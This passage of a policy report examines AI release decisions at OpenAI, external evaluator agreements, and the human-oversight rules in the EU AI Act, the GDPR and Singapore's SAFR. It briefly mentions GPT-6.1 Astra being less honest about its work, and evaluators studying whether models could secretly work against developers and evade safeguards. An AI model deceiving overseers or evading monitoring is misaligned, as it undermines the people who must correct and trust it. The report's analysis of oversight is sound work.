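Commercial pressure affects both levels. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and called this streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The court has not yet ruled on that claim. The structure itself also creates a conflict, because executives usually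 hold shares or depend on investors who do, and a board that repeatedly blocks products may lose the executives it needs.

There are still good reasons to let management decide. Its staff built the model, know which tests were unreliable and can find out within hours whether a fault is easy to fix. Managers can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it halted training in September. And if one executive decides, nobody can later claim that a committee was responsible. This last argument is weaker in practice, because the public still doesn't know who made the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. OpenAI could fix that by publishing, with each release or refusal, the name of the person who decided and whether the advisory group agreed.

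### What outside evaluators can do

Outsiders have less to lose than insiders when a release is delayed. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

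OpenAI signed its first agreements with evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each evaluator will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. According to OpenAI, evaluators can see some of the same internal material as its researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

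In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi considers the four firms credible and the work valuable, but argues that access to "some" material, depending on the task, falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, because an employee can follow a suspicion from one system to another, while an evaluator with access for a set task has to know what to ask for. OpenAI has described this arrangement as a first phase, so it may still keep the promise.

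Apollo's terms with OpenAI give it partial independence as an evaluator. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and how it limits the report, but perhaps not what the engineer said.

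As ITPro and thezvi describe the agreements, the firms examine OpenAI's work and, like the auditor in the table-deletion example, only report what they find. They don't approve or block releases. Giving them a veto over every release would be difficult. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Cyber within about nine weeks, roughly half the length of Apollo's assessment. Outside reviewers with a veto would either delay most of these models by months or approve them after a brief look. They might also hesitate to block a release if they needed the company's goodwill for their next contract.

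Evaluators could instead audit how the company makes its decisions, and have a veto only over the few models that reach the Critical level. It also matters who chooses the evaluators. OpenAI selected its own, whereas Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of its Risk Reports and would have to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's arrangement is better because the Trust has no shares to protect, though Anthropic still makes the initial choice.

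### Shared limits and how to measure them

A company that refuses a release may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI made this argument in a proposal by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, published around the start of December 2026. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the two want developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI says its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. With common thresholds, a careful company would lose less by waiting, because its rivals would have to wait too.

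OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$th piece of a text of $N$ pieces, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is a poor basis for approving releases on its own, although it is precise and takes little compute to measure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The published values also come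 from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

A perplexity score also wouldn't have identified the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor but less honest about its work. OpenAI proposes to combine the score with other tests, and to base the safeguards for the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model. Those tests would matter more for a release decision than the score. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, so for now each company would still judge whether its own model had passed.

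## What the law requires of human reviewers

AI companies largely decide for themselves who approves the release of a model, but organisations that use AI to make decisions about people have less freedom, at least in Europe. The EU's AI Act lists what the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions in which no person has a meaningful part. US state laws on insurance denials focus on who may refuse a claim. The European rules are more detailed about what the reviewer must understand and be able to change, but they don't set a minimum reading time or the share of errors the reviewer must catch.

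### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its oversight rules cover only high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine as examples of high-risk areas. Software development is not on the Act's list of high-risk areas, so these rules don't normally apply to the permission prompts in a coding agent.

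*Article 14*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that an overseer can do five things. The table's examples use an invented tool that ranks job applicants.

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | She knows that the tool often misjudges people with career breaks |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that a low rank may put her off a good applicant |
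| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80" means an 80 per cent match or a place in the top fifth |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can interview someone the tool ranked last |
| Stop the system safely | She can halt the ranking for all applicants |

Of the five powers in the table-deletion example, the article covers overriding and stopping. It requires approval before action only for biometric identification. It doesn't give the overseer a right to escalate a case or any say in which cases reach her. It also doesn't require separation of duties, so an employer could appoint the manager who is in a hurry as the overseer.

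The rule on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it requires only awareness. A provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, an overseer can know about the bias and still follow bad advice. Asking her to record her own opinion before she sees the ranking would probably help more, but Article 14 doesn't require that.

### Two people for a biometric match

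Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Article 14(5) requires dual approval, so a deployer may not act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act's explanatory text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, so an operator who started the search can give one of the two approvals.

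The word "separately" matters. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and simply copies it half the time, the figure rises to

$$0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 5.5\%$$

Even reviewers who never speak to each other may do worse than 1 per cent, because a close lookalike can fool both of them.

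The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so a country that uses the exception removes the second check where a mistake may do the most harm.

Police searches of recorded footage have a different safeguard. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a court, or an authority whose decision is binding, for permission before the search or within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They don't need permission to make a first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The judge is independent of the police, which the second reviewer need not be, but decides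 whether the search is justified, and a justified search can still find the wrong person.

### Competence, authority and support

Article 26 also requires every deployer of a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. The duty to escalate falls on the organisation, so an overseer who spots a fault depends on her employer to report it.

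The Act doesn't define "support", but a court could reasonably read it to include enough time for each case. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim, as the Cigna documents describe, may have the competence and authority to pay it but hardly has the support to review it. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and a company could cite that freedom to defend a heavy caseload.

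Proving compliance is also difficult. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who holds a role, but little about what they know or how many cases they handle. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs may record that a reviewer clicked "accept", but they will show which documents she opened only if someone designed the system to record that.

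### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change.

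The delay will last longer for many existing systems. If a company first sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make oversight easier. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

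European Union legislators also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the "necessary" competence once Article 26 applies.

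Legislators agreed to the delay mainly because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the Act. Providers can use a harmonised standard to help show that they meet a legal requirement, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The standard for human oversight is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, lists the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of public consultation as 7 October.

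European standards bodies can publish a late AI standard without a final vote if the consultation on it ends in a positive vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that comments will then wait for the next version. If the bodies use this route for the oversight standard, a flaw reported in September 2026 could remain in the first edition. That may be acceptable if it means having a standard before December 2027. A bigger limitation is that the draft, according to DIN, is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may be less helpful to a hospital or bank that buys a system and has to staff the review queue.

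### When a human makes the decision under the GDPR

Until then, the main European rule on human involvement in decisions about individuals is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision.

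Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a human makes the decision, neither the article nor these rights apply. An organisation can therefore reduce its obligations by adding a reviewer, and the review costs less if the reviewer does less work.

European data protection authorities wrote in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A bank employee who sees only a credit score and an "approve" button would fail this test even if the bank let her override the score, because she has no other information on which to base a different decision.

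### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test to Uber on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. When the drivers asked how the decisions were made, Uber replied that they were not solely automated, because staff on a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases.

The court found this human involvement little more than symbolic, mainly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. None of the reviewers had ever spoken to the drivers. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court had accepted Uber's account of human review, so the result depended heavily on how much proof each court demanded.

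Holding the missing evidence against Uber seems right, because only the company could know what its reviewers had done. The Cigna patients in California, by contrast, have to show how doctors reviewed their claims, even though Cigna holds the records.

The court's point about speaking to the drivers is harder to apply elsewhere. A radiologist can read a mammogram well without meeting the woman. But a driver accused of fraud may know why a journey looked strange, perhaps because a road was closed or a passenger changed the destination. The reviewer needs that information to do better than the software. The ruling doesn't establish that the drivers were innocent or how long a proper review should take.

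### SCHUFA's credit scores

On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the decision was the lender's.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also saw a gap in the law if only the lender counted as making a decision, because the woman could not get an explanation from SCHUFA and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

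The Amsterdam judges asked what the reviewers had done, while the Luxembourg judges relied on how closely decisions followed the score, which a regulator can measure more easily. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 people with low scores, the score in effect determines the decision. Allegheny County's staff followed the tool's default in only 61 per cent of high-scoring reports, so their decisions would be much harder to call automatic.

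Even a careful reviewer will usually agree with a very accurate score. In that situation, the consequence under SCHUFA is fairly mild. The ruling brings the score within Article 22, so the agency needs one of the legal grounds for automated decisions and has to explain the logic behind the score, but the ruling doesn't ban scoring. People can reasonably expect an explanation of a score that nearly always determines the result, however carefully somebody checks it.

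### Green's case against mandatory oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that better definitions of oversight will solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people can't do what these policies require because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly.

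Green's more serious charge is that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. An agency that wants to use an inaccurate or unfair algorithm can point to the human in charge, which gives the public a false sense of security. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result, even though they chose the system and the employee often had no real way to check it.

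The evidence on bail judges and permission prompts supports Green's view of what people can do. Larimer County's social workers and the Swedish radiologists are counterexamples, but both groups had good information and a tested procedure, and a legal duty to oversee doesn't provide either.

Whether oversight legitimises a bad tool depends on what else the law requires. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, human oversight is meant to deal with risks that remain after the system has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data quality. A provider therefore can't lawfully sell an inaccurate system on the grounds that someone will be watching it. Green's criticism applies more to the GDPR, because adding a human can take a decision out of Article 22.

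One reply to Green is that a person with authority over a decision is valuable even if she doesn't make it more accurate, because she can listen to the applicant, give reasons and correct an obvious mistake. The Uber drivers wanted someone to hear them, and a more accurate fraud detector would not have given them that. This is a good argument for giving people a human to appeal to, but a weaker one for having a reviewer check every decision, because she may have no time to listen to anyone. Her authority also shouldn't relieve the people who bought the system of responsibility for it.

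Another reply, which Green accepts, is that organisations can test oversight before they rely on it. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The AI Act requires less. Public authorities may use a high-risk system only if it is listed in an EU database, which lets people find out about the system but gives them no power to reject it.

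### Whether anyone can check compliance

Langer and colleagues' position paper, which reports no experiment, describes two ways an auditor could verify the duties in Article 14. The first is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. A checklist costs little, but an organisation could tick every item and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The second is to watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs. This gives real evidence, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may not hold for another workplace.

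They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment when the answers are unclear. A checklist seems adequate for the stop button, which either works or doesn't, but not for automation bias.

A test also has to measure both kinds of mistake. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $h$ the share of those that the overseer corrects, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

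$$e(1-h) + (1-e)f$$

Suppose 2 per cent of outputs are wrong. An overseer who corrects 80 per cent of them sounds impressive, but if she also overrides 5 per cent of the correct ones, the error rate rises from 2 to 5.3 per cent. She reduces errors only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about 1.6 per cent of the correct outputs. (This counts both mistakes as equally bad. If missing a wrong output does far more harm, a higher rate of mistaken overrides may be worthwhile.)

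Such tests need a fair number of errors. If an overseer catches 40 of 50 wrong outputs, her score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, an auditor would have to watch her review about 2,500 cases to see 50 errors. Planting errors is faster, but if every fifth case is wrong, she will probably be more alert than usual and catch a larger share of errors than she does in her normal work.

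A provider that sells one system to hundreds of customers can afford these costs. Dratsch and colleagues needed only 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms for their study. A provider could run a similar study for each major version, and deployers could occasionally plant a few errors in their own queues. Langer and colleagues worry about small businesses, which have neither compliance departments nor researchers. Dividing the work this way would spare those businesses most of the expense.

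Some duties would remain hard to test. An auditor can plant a wrong diagnosis because doctors can establish the right one, but unfair treatment is harder to plant because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

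### Singapore's rules for agents in finance

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework it developed with banks and financial technology companies. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the framework's premise is that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene, so institutions need automatic safeguards to keep the agents within set mandates and risk limits.

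WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* addresses how to authorise an agent's actions, when to bring in a person, and what to record for each decision. For example, a hypothetical bank's agent might have a mandate to pay invoices of up to $10,000 from suppliers the bank already knows. The software would let these payments through, ask an employee to review larger payments or those to new suppliers, and block transfers to private accounts. It would record each proposed payment, the rule that applied and the result.

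| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | SAFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What the overseer can do | Whether a person really decides | What the agent proposes to do |
| Human involvement | Oversight during use, and two people for a biometric match | A right to human intervention in some automated decisions | Review when an action meets set conditions |
| Records or information | System logs for at least six months | Meaningful information about the logic | A record of each decision |
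| Legal force | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding since May 2018 | Voluntary |

SAFR's approach is easier to verify than Article 14's. An auditor can send the agent a $12,000 invoice and see whether it stops, without measuring anyone's state of mind. The approach should also tire reviewers less, because they see only the cases outside the mandate. But it depends on the mandate being right, and a fraudulent invoice for $9,000 from a familiar supplier would pass. The employee who reviews the larger payments also needs the competence, authority and time that European law is meant to secure.

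The framework has no legal force. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. According to Pan's article in The Business Times, the Monetary Authority of Singapore has separate guidelines on AI risk, in which it urges institutions to apply controls in proportion to their exposure.

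Pan also raises the practical problem of adjusting an agent's mandate when circumstances change. He asked a senior banker whether a bank could do this immediately, and the banker called it a hard question that needed more analysis. A payment limit that is sensible on a normal day may be far too high during a wave of fraud. A bank that uses mandates therefore has to decide who may tighten one immediately and who must approve loosening it again.
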